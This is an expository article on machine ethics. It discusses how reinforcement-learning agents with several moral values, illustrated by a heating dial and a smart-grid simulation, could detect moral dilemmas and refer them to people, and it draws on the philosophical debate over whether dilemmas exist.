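# Defining moral dilemmas for artificial agents that face continuous choices

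## Agents, moral values and continuous choices

Machine ethics is a branch of artificial intelligence research concerned with building moral considerations into the decisions of artificial agents. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action and then observes what follows. Designers often want one agent to respect several moral values at once. A program that runs the heating and battery of a house might have to keep the residents comfortable, stay within their budget, leave enough energy for the neighbours and avoid polluting energy sources. It can probably do all four on a mild night with energy to spare, but it may not be able to on a cold evening during a shortage. If it can't, somebody has to decide which value to compromise.

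Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, in *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, argue that machines alone should not settle such cases, which they call dilemmas. An agent could choose at random or take whichever action does the least total harm, but they doubt that either rule would match what users, regulators and other stakeholders expect. They would rather have the agent handle the simple cases and refer the hard ones to a person. This requires a test for telling the two apart. If the test flags too few situations, the agent makes moral choices that nobody knows about. Flagging too many would leave the user answering so many questions that the automation loses its point, a worry Chaput raises in *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, chapter six of his thesis.

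In a close parallel from research on automated traffic, *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) adopts a definition under which an agent is in conflict when, given its beliefs, no available strategy clearly outperforms the others. It uses "conflict delegation" to mean handing the decision to an outside authority, such as a human driver. Philosophers dispute what a moral dilemma is, but whichever definition a designer adopts, the agent has to apply it using quantities it has. For an agent that learns by trial and error, those quantities are rewards and Q-values.

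### Rewards and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent in a given situation (called a "state") takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the action was. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been correct, so it has to discover good actions by trying many of them in many situations and keeping track of the rewards.

An action with a high immediate reward can leave the agent worse off later, so learning algorithms also add up future rewards, usually counting later ones for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, and a reward two steps away by γ². For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 might choose between heating a house at full power and at half power over three steps. Full power drains the battery, so its rewards are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, while half power brings 0.5, 0.6 and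 0.6. The discounted totals are 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 1.071 for full power and 0.5 + 0.54 + 0.486 = 1.526 for half power, so half power is the better choice despite its smaller immediate reward.

The Q-value of an action in a situation is the agent's learned estimate of this discounted total. Chaput calls it the action's "interest". Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, give the standard rule for learning it, which the agent applies after every step:

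Q(s, a) ← α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ] + (1 − α) Q(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward and s′ the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 0.5, the best next Q-value is 3, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, then the bracket equals 3.2 and the new estimate is 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.12.

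All of this assumes a single reward. An agent with several moral values can instead receive a vector with one number per value, and its Q-values then become vectors too. This gives the agent more information, but it can no longer simply take the action with the highest Q-value. In *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, the second chapter of his thesis, Chaput compares two situations worth (1, 0.5) and (0.8, 2). Each is higher on one entry and lower on the other, so neither is the highest overall.

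### From lists of actions to quantities

Most work in machine ethics has used discrete domains, where the agent chooses from a short list. In the trolley problem, the agent can pull the lever or do nothing. In a case that Louise Dennis contributed to a public database of dilemmas, a smart home detects someone smoking marijuana and can do nothing, alert the adults, or alert the police. With so few options, a designer can mark which principles each one satisfies or violates.

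An agent deciding how much electricity a house should draw in the next hour can't list all its possible actions. In a continuous domain like this one, situations and actions are real numbers, and there are infinitely many of each. A designer could divide the range from 0 to 1,000 watt-hours into steps of one watt-hour, which gives 1,001 actions. Chaput's second chapter shows how quickly that number grows. If the agent also decides how much to buy, there are 1,001 × 1,001 combinations, slightly over a million, and with six quantities to set there are about 10¹⁸. Situations raise the same difficulty. A designer may want a graded measure of fairness, such as the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for perfect inequality, while a discrete model would record only "fair" or "unfair".

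The size of the space is partly an engineering problem, which a learner can get around by grouping neighbouring situations and actions. The moral problem is harder. Suppose drawing 500 Wh was acceptable yesterday and the agent now considers drawing 600 Wh in a similar situation. If actions are only marked as "satisfies" or "violates", the agent cannot work out whether the extra 100 Wh changes the verdict. Each action serves each value to some degree, so a definition of dilemma for this setting has to account for degrees.

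### Combining several scores into one

The simplest way to handle scores for several values is scalarisation, which combines them into one number, for example by an average or a weighted sum. An action that scores 1 on one value and 0.2 on another gets an average of 0.6, and ordinary reinforcement learning still works. But quite different sets of scores can produce the same number. Chaput calls these cases collisions and gives one example for the average and one for the minimum. Collisions are just as easy to construct for a sum with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and for a product, two rules that Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin used in experiments.

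| Rule | Scores of one action | Scores of another | Both come to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Minimum | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 |
| Weighted sum, 0.8 and 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| Product | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.09 |

Better weights only change which vectors get the same output. They cannot remove the problem, because any continuous function from two or more numbers to one gives some different inputs the same output.

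An agent that averages its estimates across moral values loses information it needs to decide when to ask someone. In Chaput's sixth chapter, an agent has learned a Q-value of 0.5 for each of three actions, so they look interchangeable. Separate estimates for each value could have been (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first action would then serve both values moderately, while each of the others would serve one value at the full expense of the other. An agent that stores only the averages cannot detect this choice, so it cannot ask anyone about it.

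Scalarisation has also drawn more general complaints. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes the usual workflow, in which an engineer writes a single reward function, runs the learner, looks at the behaviour and adjusts the function if the result is unsatisfactory. The engineer is guessing the preferences of the people who ought to decide, such as a government when the system manages a reservoir. Weights and outcomes may also not relate linearly, so doubling the weight on power output need not double the output. If the agent later behaves unexpectedly, a combined reward makes it hard to explain why.

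Scalarisation can still suit some problems. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) sets out three scenarios in which converting a problem to a single objective is impossible, infeasible or undesirable, which leaves room for others where conversion does no harm. If a household had fixed priorities and could state them accurately as weights, a weighted sum would pick the action it wanted. But the sum would not show whether that action sacrificed one of the values, and a test for dilemmas needs that information.

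Pareto dominance is a way to compare vectors without weights. An action Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. In symbols, x dominates y when xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every value i and xⱼ > yⱼ for some value j. The Pareto front is the set of actions that no other action dominates. These definitions are also standard outside ethics. *MoFlow* (2026), a method for generating automated workflows, applies them where one workflow is more accurate and another is cheaper.

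Of the vectors above, (0.2, 0.8) dominates (0.2, 0.2), because it is equal on one value and higher on the other. The minimum scores both actions 0.2, even though the first is better. The average always scores a dominating action higher, because raising any entry raises the average. It gives (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same score, but none of these dominates another. If they are the only options, all three form the Pareto front. A fourth action at (0.4, 0.5) would not be on the front, because (0.5, 0.5) dominates it.

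### A heating dial

A small invented example makes it possible to check definitions by hand. An agent controls a heating dial with a single setting x, which can take any value from 0 (off) to 1 (full power). Two moral values are at stake, with these scores:

ecology = 1 − x²

comfort = 1 − (1 − x)²

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The agent makes only one decision, so there are no future rewards to discount, and each score is both the reward and the Q-value.

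| Setting x | Ecology | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.9375 | 0.4375 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.4375 | 0.9375 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Turning the dial up always raises comfort and lowers ecology, but the trade-off changes along the way. Going from 0 to 0.25 raises comfort by 0.4375 and lowers ecology by 0.0625, while going from 0.75 to 1 raises comfort by only 0.0625 and lowers ecology by 0.4375. The settings 0.25 and 0.75 also have the same average, 0.6875, although a resident would easily tell them apart.

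### The smart-grid simulation

Chaput and his co-authors developed their criterion for continuous domains on a much richer case, a simulated smart grid. *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, the third chapter of the thesis, describes it most fully. A neighbourhood shares a small local grid that has its own power source, such as a hydroelectric plant. Every building has solar panels and a battery, and can also trade with the national grid, whose energy comes from more polluting sources.

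Each building is one agent, acting on behalf of the people inside. The buildings are households, offices and schools, and Chaput took their hourly energy needs from a public dataset for buildings in Anchorage, Alaska. A household can move up to 2,500 Wh with each kind of action and store 500 Wh. An office can move up to 14,100 Wh and store 2,500 Wh, and a school can move up to 205,000 Wh and store 10,000 Wh.

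At each step an agent receives 11 observations. Three are private to the building: the charge in its battery, its comfort at the previous step, and its running balance of profits and costs from trading energy. The other eight are common to all agents:

- the hour of the day
- the energy now available in the local grid
- the equity of comfort between buildings
- the energy wasted at the previous step
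- the amount by which consumption exceeded the energy available
- the share of exchanges that did not involve the national grid
- the median comfort
- the proportion of buildings with less than half the median comfort

The agent responds with six numbers, which it can set at the same time. They determine how much energy it consumes from the local grid, stores from the local grid, consumes from its battery, gives from its battery to the local grid, buys from the national grid and sells to the national grid. The learning algorithm uses numbers between 0 and 1, and the simulator scales them to the size of the building, so 0.5 means 1,250 Wh for a household and 102,500 Wh for a school.

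Four moral values supply the rewards. The thesis chapter and the later paper with Matignon and Guillermin use different names for two of them.

| Moral value | Name in the third chapter | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Security of supply | Improving the building's own comfort is moral |
| Affordability | Affordability | Making the building pay too much is immoral |
| Equity | Inclusiveness | Making comfort more equal across buildings is moral |
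| Environmental sustainability | Environmental sustainability | Avoiding purchases from and sales to the national grid is moral |

These rules approximate the values, sometimes roughly. The environmental rule counts transactions with the national grid rather than emissions, so a household scores lower for selling its surplus solar power to the grid. Chaput adapted the values from literature written for policymakers. He acknowledges that the designers made these choices without consulting prospective users, and he thinks a real deployment would require consulting them.

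He chose a grid over trolley cases for two reasons. Philosophers devised the trolley problem to bring out the difference between killing and letting die, and he does not consider it a realistic setting for training or testing an agent. The grid also produces both easy and hard hours. When energy is plentiful, an agent can keep its building warm and still leave enough for the others, although it should not take more than it needs. When energy is short, which Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin say is most of the time in their set-up, agents that all pursue their own comfort will together consume more than there is. The agent receives the same 11 numbers in both kinds of hour, and the line between them depends partly on thresholds that a person sets.

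## Choosing which notion of dilemma to encode

In everyday speech, almost any hard choice can be called a dilemma. Philosophers use narrower definitions, and they disagree about which one is right and whether any real situation fits them. A designer has to choose one anyway, because the definition determines which situations the agent refers to a person.

### The standard definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives three features of a moral dilemma and adds a fourth from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong:

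1. The agent ought to do each of two (or more) actions.
2. The agent can do each of them.
3. The agent cannot do both (or all) of them.
4. Neither requirement overrides the other.

In Sophocles's *Antigone*, Polyneices dies fighting against his own city, Thebes. Its ruler, Creon, forbids anyone to bury him. Polyneices's sister Antigone ought to bury him, and she also ought to obey Creon. She can do either but not both.

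Small changes to the story show what the clauses exclude. If Antigone merely wanted to bury her brother and had no duty to do so, a duty would conflict with a desire, and the first clause would fail. If the body had washed out to sea, she could not bury him whatever she decided, so the second clause would fail and her loss would involve no choice. If Creon's order expired at sundown, she could fulfil both duties by waiting.

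The fourth clause is harder to check because it calls for a moral judgement. As Sayre-McCord notes in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013), Antigone seems to think she is not in a dilemma. She defends the burial as the right thing to do, and two other characters agree with her. Anyone who sides with them will say that her duty to her brother overrides Creon's order. Plato gives a less controversial example. A man has borrowed a weapon, and its owner asks for it back while out of his mind. The duty to prevent harm clearly overrides the duty to return a borrowed item, so this is a conflict but not a dilemma.

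Whether a case counts as a dilemma also depends on what counts as a requirement. In *Moral Dilemmas*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) calls a moral reason a requirement if it would be wrong not to act on it without an adequate justification or excuse. Suppose Carol can help only one of two equally needy people. She has a moral reason to help each, but passing over one of them need not be wrong if she helps enough other people at other times. Now suppose David has made two promises and can keep only one. Each promise gives him a requirement, so his case, unlike Carol's, can meet the standard definition.

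Overriding a requirement does not cancel it. Someone who misses lunch with a friend to help an accident victim has done the right thing, but still owes the friend an explanation. Sinnott-Armstrong compares requirements to physical forces, which keep acting on an object even when a stronger force determines where it goes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two problems with trying to prevent dilemmas by ranking principles so that the higher one always takes priority. First, preventing a serious harm matters more than keeping a promise, but an important promise can matter more than preventing a mild harm, so neither principle should always take priority. Second, a single principle can conflict with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will die, and tells her that both will die if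 she refuses. She has the same reason to save each child. An agent that always ranked comfort above ecology would face a similar conflict if it could keep only one of two residents warm.

### Two arguments that dilemmas are impossible

Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for dilemmas. This view is appealing partly because a theory that recommends two incompatible actions gives poor guidance. Those who deny that dilemmas exist also try to show that the idea leads to a contradiction.

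OA means "the agent ought to do A", and ¬ means "not". OA and OB do not contradict each other, even if the agent cannot do both A and B. OA and O¬A do not contradict each other either, because the negation of OA is ¬OA, "it is not the case that the agent ought to do A". Those who argue that moral dilemmas are impossible therefore need extra principles to derive a contradiction.

One argument uses "ought implies can", the principle that an agent ought to do something only if it can. It combines this with agglomeration, the principle that if an agent ought to do each of two things, it ought to do both.

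| Line | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA | Dilemma |
| 2 | OB | Dilemma |
| 3 | The agent cannot do both A and B | Dilemma |
| 4 | If OA and OB, then O(A and B) | Agglomeration |
| 5 | If O(A and B), then the agent can do both A and B | Ought implies can |
| 6 | O(A and B) | Lines 1, 2 and 4 |
| 7 | ¬O(A and B) | Lines 3 and 5 |

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the first five lines is false. Opponents conclude that nobody is ever in a dilemma. Defenders have to give up line 4 or line 5.

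Bernard Williams gave up agglomeration in his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency". *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen 2011) quotes his reason: people who know they are in a conflict think they ought to do each thing, but not that they ought to do both, just as they can do each but not both. Fives (2024), restating Williams's later work, points out that "ought implies can" rules out conflicts only when combined with agglomeration.

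Beirlaen accepts the diagnosis but thinks Williams went too far, and borrows a case from John Horty to show why. The law says that Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist, so he ought not to fight. Anyone would infer that he ought to perform alternative service, but that inference depends on agglomeration to combine the two requirements. Beirlaen would therefore keep the principle when the agent can meet both requirements and suspend it otherwise. A program could follow the same rule by treating its requirements as one joint requirement as long as some action meets them all, and flagging the situation when none does.

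Other defenders, including E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg, gave up "ought implies can". A standard objection to that principle concerns Adams, who ought to meet Brown at five o'clock and has to leave work by half past four to get there. He decides to stay at his desk until it is too late to make the meeting, so by "ought implies can" he no longer ought to go. That would make it suspiciously easy to escape an obligation. Beirlaen replies that someone who deliberately makes himself unable to act is not acting with the rationality that morality presupposes. This may be true of Adams, but it doesn't settle whether he is still obligated to meet Brown once he can no longer get there in time.

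Some philosophers, including McConnell (1978) in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, reserve the term "genuine moral dilemma" for conflicts that arise through no fault of the agent. An agent that drains its battery in the afternoon and cannot heat the house in the evening has brought the problem on itself. A test that covers only the evening will detect the shortage but miss the bad decision that caused it. The cause may not matter much for deciding whether to ask a person now, but it would matter a good deal to someone checking whether the agent had learned to plan.

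The second argument uses deontic consistency, the principle that if an agent ought to do something, it is not also true that the agent ought not to do it. It also uses a closure principle, which says that if an agent ought to do one thing, and doing it necessarily brings about another, then the agent ought to bring about the second. The argument does not need "ought implies can".

| Line | Claim | Basis |
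|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA | Dilemma |
| 2 | OB | Dilemma |
| 3 | The agent cannot do both A and B | Dilemma |
| 4 | Doing B necessarily means not doing A | Line 3 |
| 5 | If OB, then O¬A | Line 4 and closure |
| 6 | O¬A | Lines 2 and 5 |
| 7 | ¬O¬A | Line 1 and deontic consistency |

Antigone cannot bury her brother without disobeying Creon. If she ought to bury him, then by closure she ought to disobey, although she also ought to obey.

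The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this the better argument because its principles have a stronger claim to be true by definition, but most of the debate has been about agglomeration, perhaps because of Williams's influence. Deontic consistency is especially hard to reject because it follows from two modest assumptions: whatever is obligatory is permissible, and an action is permissible exactly when there is no obligation not to do it. Even Lemmon, who defended the possibility of dilemmas, thought that a logic of obligation without deontic consistency would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

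Many defenders therefore reject closure. They can cite the Good Samaritan paradox: if someone ought to help a robbery victim, closure seems to imply that the robbery ought to have happened, since there can be no victim to help without a robbery. Others deny that whatever is obligatory is permissible. As Sayre-McCord explains their view, one set of considerations can make an action a duty while an independent set makes it contrary to duty. Holbo (2002), in *Moral Dilemmas and the Logic of Obligation*, compares dilemmas to checkmate, where a player must move out of check, must never move into it, and has no legal move, yet nobody thinks this makes chess illogical.

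Neither argument settles the matter. If the only reason to reject a principle is that it excludes dilemmas, each side is assuming what the other denies. Sayre-McCord tries to resolve the dispute with the moral premise that it is unfair to demand the impossible. He thinks a theory that makes Sophie a wrongdoer treats a victim as a culprit. Any theory with dilemmas has a fairer counterpart, which replaces "do A" and "do B" with "do A or B" wherever the agent can't do both. He takes seriously the objection that this describes a better morality rather than the one we have, just as people can agree that a different tax law would be fairer without concluding that it is the law. He answers that morality differs from law because finding a fairer set of moral principles is a reason to doubt that the old ones were correct.

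Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, uses the logic of obligation to reach the same "A or B" requirement. He accepts that some conflicts are insoluble, but thinks the agent's only obligation then is to satisfy one side or the other.

A designer can therefore put off settling part of this dispute, since Brink and Williams could agree that neither side of a conflict prevails and still disagree about whether the agent does wrong by choosing. On Brink's view, either choice is permissible, so an agent that flipped a coin would violate no obligation. But Chaput and his co-authors' objection to random choice would still apply, because it does not depend on either option being wrong.

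### What guilt can prove

Defenders of dilemmas also appeal to moral residue, meaning the guilt, remorse or duty to make amends that remains after a choice. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French forces, but his mother lived with him and he was her one consolation. He will feel guilty for abandoning her if he leaves and for not fighting if he stays, and the guilt seems appropriate either way. Guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, so he does wrong whatever he chooses.

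McConnell replies that the student's feeling could be regret. Remorse involves believing that one has done wrong, while regret only requires that something bad has happened or something good has been lost. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic is right to regret the pain she causes, but she hasn't done wrong if the operation saves his life. Some bad feeling is clearly appropriate for the student too, but calling it remorse assumes that he has done wrong, which the argument was supposed to prove.

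Other cases weaken the link between guilt and wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a careful driver, Bill, who kills a boy whose sled slides under the car. Bill could not have seen him and is not at fault, but most people would understand his guilt and find it strange if he felt none. Amends can also be appropriate without wrongdoing. A coach who rightly picks Agnes over Belinda for the team may still encourage Belinda and give her advice. Sinnott-Armstrong reports that defenders of dilemmas reply that requirements on both sides best explain why remorse, an apology or compensation is appropriate after either choice. But regret and ordinary decency can explain many of the same reactions, so the argument from residue does not prove that dilemmas exist.

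It does support a weaker claim, that the student gives up something morally important whichever way he decides. A machine test can use this claim without attributing feelings to the agent, because separate Q-values show what each action gives up. But the medic also gives up something important, even though one of her actions is clearly right, so a test based only on losses would flag her case as a dilemma too.

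### Not knowing what to do

People who face a hard choice may not know which requirement prevails. Philosophers call this an epistemic conflict. In an ontological conflict, neither requirement prevails, however much the person knows, and only conflicts of this kind could be genuine dilemmas. Both sides of the debate over whether genuine dilemmas exist accept that epistemic conflicts occur, and Nair (2015) points out in *Moral dilemmas* that the hard cases philosophers cite might show only that people don't know which requirement prevails.

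McConnell uses this possibility to argue against dilemmas. Sartre's student sought advice, which seems sensible. But a friend who told him that he was in a genuine dilemma and ought to do each of two incompatible things would not have helped him. Seeking advice makes sense if there is a right answer that the student doesn't know. Defenders of dilemmas can reply that people in a dilemma can't be sure they are in one, so asking is still reasonable. McConnell then asks how anyone could tell a genuine dilemma from an apparent one. He knows of no criterion, and doubts that defenders could offer one without making some reasonable requests for advice look irrational.

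A designer can give a machine a criterion for detecting dilemmas, but the machine then detects them relative to the designer's standard, which is less than McConnell was asking for. The machine can also be wrong about them. An agent that has rarely tried moderate heating may have wrongly learned that it leaves the house cold, and so detect a conflict between comfort and ecology. More experience would remove that apparent conflict. But the agent cannot learn from experience whether comfort outweighs ecology if its rewards contain no information about their relative importance.

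*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin, 2023) divides dilemmas into three kinds. Ontological dilemmas are symmetrical cases like Sophie's. Ethical dilemmas arise when someone has to choose between values or ethical frameworks, and epistemic dilemmas come from people's limited ability to understand a situation and predict what will follow. The paper's washing machine example shows that ignorance can hide a conflict as well as create one. A resident who wants to do the laundry may not know that the grid is under strain and that running the machine could require starting a coal plant. An agent with access to the grid's status can reveal a conflict between comfort and ecology that the resident would otherwise miss.

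### Too many obligations, or no permissible action

An agent can face a dilemma because it has several obligations it can't all fulfill, or because everything it could do is wrong. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, calls the first an obligation dilemma and the second a prohibition dilemma, and finds the case against obligation dilemmas much stronger. If Sartre's student and Sophie are in dilemmas, his is an obligation dilemma and hers is a prohibition dilemma.

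Whether dilemmas are possible depends partly on how obligation is defined. Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, calls an action strongly obligatory if it is permissible and none of its alternatives is. Two incompatible actions can't both be strongly obligatory, since each would have to be the only permissible one. An action is weakly obligatory if none of its alternatives is permissible, whether or not the action itself is. When everything is wrong, every action is therefore weakly obligatory, and this is coherent. In Vallentyne's example, a club's rules absolutely forbid members to break promises, so a member who has made two conflicting promises will violate the rules whatever she does.

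Prohibition dilemmas also suit a continuous domain better. A designer can't list the obligatory settings of a heating dial, but can give the agent a way to check whether any given setting is permissible. The agent is in a dilemma if no setting is permissible.

All of these definitions concern a single agent. In the smart grid, there might be enough energy to keep either of two households warm, but not both. Neither household's agent would face a dilemma when judged by its own values. Philosophers call such cases interpersonal conflicts, and they disagree about whether a moral theory has to prevent them. A designer who wants the agents to detect these conflicts has to include the neighbours' interests in each agent's values, as the equity reward does.

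### From requirements to values

People usually either keep a promise or break it, but comfort and ecology come in degrees. A house that scores 0.75 on comfort has neither met nor broken a requirement until somebody decides how much comfort is enough. Rewards are more like Carol's reasons to help than David's promises, in that more is better but there is no level below which the agent counts as doing wrong.

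The heating dial from the previous section shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose a resident demands at least 0.7 on both values. Ecology, 1 − x², reaches 0.7 at any setting up to about 0.548, and comfort, 1 − (1 − x)², reaches it from about 0.452 upwards, so any setting between those two figures meets both demands. If the resident demands 0.8 instead, the setting must be at most 0.447 for ecology and at least 0.553 for comfort. The agent can meet each demand alone but not both together, as in clauses 2 and 3 of the standard definition. Only the resident's standard has changed, and on this dial any equal demand above 0.75 produces a conflict.

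Vallentyne distinguishes two ways of understanding "good enough". On a comparative reading, an action has to do well relative to its alternatives, for instance by being at least as good as half of them. Some action always meets such a standard, so there are no dilemmas. On a non-comparative reading, an action has to meet a fixed standard, such as breaking no promises. There may be no action that does, so dilemmas are possible. He thinks the debate about dilemmas depends on this difference, and that logic alone can't settle it.

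His comparative reading ranks actions overall, but an agent that compares them separately on each value can still face a dilemma. Suppose it has to reach at least 80 per cent of the best available score on each value. The best score available on the dial is 1 for each value, so the agent needs 0.8 on both, and no setting provides that. An agent with comparative standards can always meet each one separately, but it may not be able to meet them all at once. An agent with fixed standards may not be able to meet even one, since on a very cold night no setting may keep the house warm enough.

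Tassella and colleagues let the user set an ethical threshold, which is the lowest degree of satisfaction the user accepts for each moral value. A situation is a dilemma if no available action meets the threshold for every value. The same situation can therefore be a dilemma for one user and not for another, which they regard as a strength because it keeps a person involved in the decision. But it also makes the test sensitive to carelessly set thresholds. The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed calling a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. Users could apply a weaker version of her idea by checking that there is at least one situation in which the agent can meet all their thresholds together. If there is none, the thresholds probably need revising, but thresholds that conflict during a shortage may still be reasonable.

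Thresholds also change the underlying moral theory. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* (Rajczi, 2002) describes a view on which the reasons for each action are weighed and the action with the strongest support is morally required. Combined with "ought implies can", this view rules out dilemmas, because an agent with equally strong reasons for two actions is only required to do one or the other. An agent that maximises a weighted sum similarly finds either a best action or a tie, never a situation in which every action is wrong.

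Absolute prohibitions make dilemmas possible again, but only if some of them apply to what an agent allows to happen. If they covered only what it does, it could always comply by doing nothing. An agent that does nothing by leaving the heating dial at 0 lets the house go cold. A comfort threshold counts that as a failure, so it restricts what the agent allows as well as what it does. A designer who adopts thresholds for outcomes takes, perhaps unintentionally, the position that Rajczi attributes to defenders of dilemmas.

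### Four notions to choose from

The philosophical debate leaves designers with at least four notions of dilemma, and each requires them to supply something different.

| Notion | A situation is a dilemma when | The designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Broken requirements | The agent can meet each of two requirements but not both, and neither overrides the other | A list of requirements and a way to tell when one overrides another |
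| No best option | No action does better than all the others | A score for each action on each value |
| No acceptable option | Every action falls short on at least one value | A threshold for each value |
| Incommensurable options | Neither of two leading options is better, and they are not equally good | A way to represent options that the agent cannot rank |

Broken requirements are closest to what most philosophers mean by a dilemma. The best reason to use this notion is that it identifies the obligation the agent would violate. A user who learns that the agent can't both keep the house warm for a sick resident and honour a promise to supply the neighbours with energy knows what is at stake. The notion suits commitments that the agent either keeps or breaks, but is awkward for values like ecology.

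Defining a dilemma as a situation with no best option requires no weights or thresholds, so the designer makes fewer moral decisions in advance. The definition of conflict in the traffic research mentioned earlier is of this kind, as is Tassella and colleagues' initial rough description, in which all the alternatives are comparably satisfying or comparably problematic. But if "best" means best on every value, the heating dial never has a best setting, because turning it up always trades ecology for comfort, and the agent would ask for help every time. The definition also covers harmless ties, such as a choice between two equally good ways of heating the house.

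An agent that checks for acceptable options flags a situation when every action would violate a standard that somebody has set. The strongest argument for this notion is that acting alone in such situations would mean ignoring the user's stated wishes. The notion also corresponds to a prohibition dilemma, which is easier to defend against the logical objections. But users can express priorities only indirectly, through the thresholds. A user who cares more about comfort can lower the ecology threshold to 0.3, and the agent then has acceptable settings even if comfort has to reach 0.8. The user may have meant that comfort should take priority on cold nights, not that an ecology score of 0.3 is acceptable in general.

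Incommensurability explains why better information and better weights sometimes don't help. Rajczi summarises Thomas Nagel's argument that utility, justice and ideals of perfection are separate sources of value that can't be reduced to one another, and that conflicts between them may have no resolution because we can't always compare them. In such a case neither requirement overrides the other, although the two aren't exactly equal either. This would be a principled reason to involve a person. Incommensurability is difficult to encode because an agent that stores values as real numbers can always subtract one from another, even when the difference means nothing. Options can also be incommensurable when nothing morally serious is at stake.

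For values that the agent meets by degrees, "no acceptable option" is the most workable of the four. On its own it omits two clauses of the standard definition, since it doesn't require that the agent could meet each threshold separately or that neither value overrides the other. Designers can use the following questions to find such omissions in any definition:

1. Can the agent meet each requirement on its own? If it can't reach 0.8 on comfort at any setting, the user needs to know that the house will be cold, and giving up ecology won't change it.
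2. Is it impossible to meet them all together? An agent with infinitely many actions can't try each one, so it may have failed to find a suitable action that exists.
3. Does either requirement override the other? If so, the agent should follow the stronger one, as in Plato's example of the weapon, and it has no need to ask.
4. Would the agent give up something of moral weight whichever way it chose? Sartre's student would. A resident choosing between two equally efficient heaters would not.
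5. Whose standard decides? The designer, the user, a regulator or the neighbours could set the thresholds, and each could get a different answer from the same Q-values.

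## Definitions for agents with a finite list of actions

An agent with a short list of actions can look for a dilemma by checking every action in turn. Researchers in machine ethics have proposed several definitions of a dilemma for such agents. The definitions differ in what the agent should check for, and one of them includes situations that most philosophers would call temptation.

### When every decision overrides a principle

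Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, define an ethical dilemma as a situation in which the agent can't make a decision without overriding one of its principles. In symbols, where D is the set of available decisions and P the set of principles:

for every d in D, there is some p in P that d overrides

This definition is a version of "no acceptable option". It assumes the agent knows every possible decision, including doing nothing, and all the effects of each. Each effect is a fact with two opposite values, such as "five people are alive" and "five people are dead".

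Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, apply the same kind of model to a military drone. Its mission is to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before the drone reaches the launcher, a missile heads for a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can continue its mission, which saves the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

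The two decisions are evaluated under three ethical frameworks. Under the utilitarian framework, a decision is preferable only if both its good and bad effects are preferable to those of the alternative. This rule can't be used to compare civilians with factories until the designers add that people always rank above goods. Under the deontological framework, only the nature of the decision matters, and the designers assume that both decisions are good in this respect.

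The third framework, the doctrine of double effect, accepts a harmful side effect if the decision itself is good or neutral, the harm is not a means to the benefit, and the harm is proportionate. Flying into the missile's path fails the second condition because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Continuing the mission passes the first two conditions, but whether it passes the third depends on how the agent compares sets of facts. The designers assume that harming the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. Continuing therefore passes if the harm must be proportionate to at least one of the benefits, and fails if it must be proportionate to all of them.

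| Framework | Fly into the missile's path | Continue the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, people and goods not comparable | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Utilitarian, people rank above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontological | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect, harm proportionate to one benefit | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect, harm proportionate to every benefit | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

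Suppose a designer treats the three frameworks as the agent's principles. If people rank above goods, each decision fails at least one framework, so the drone faces a dilemma. If people and goods are not comparable and the agent uses the lenient test of proportionality, continuing the mission fails none of the frameworks, so there is no dilemma. Bonnemains and colleagues don't address this, because they assume that something has already identified the situation as a dilemma. Their model judges the options, and a designer would have to add a test for detecting dilemmas.

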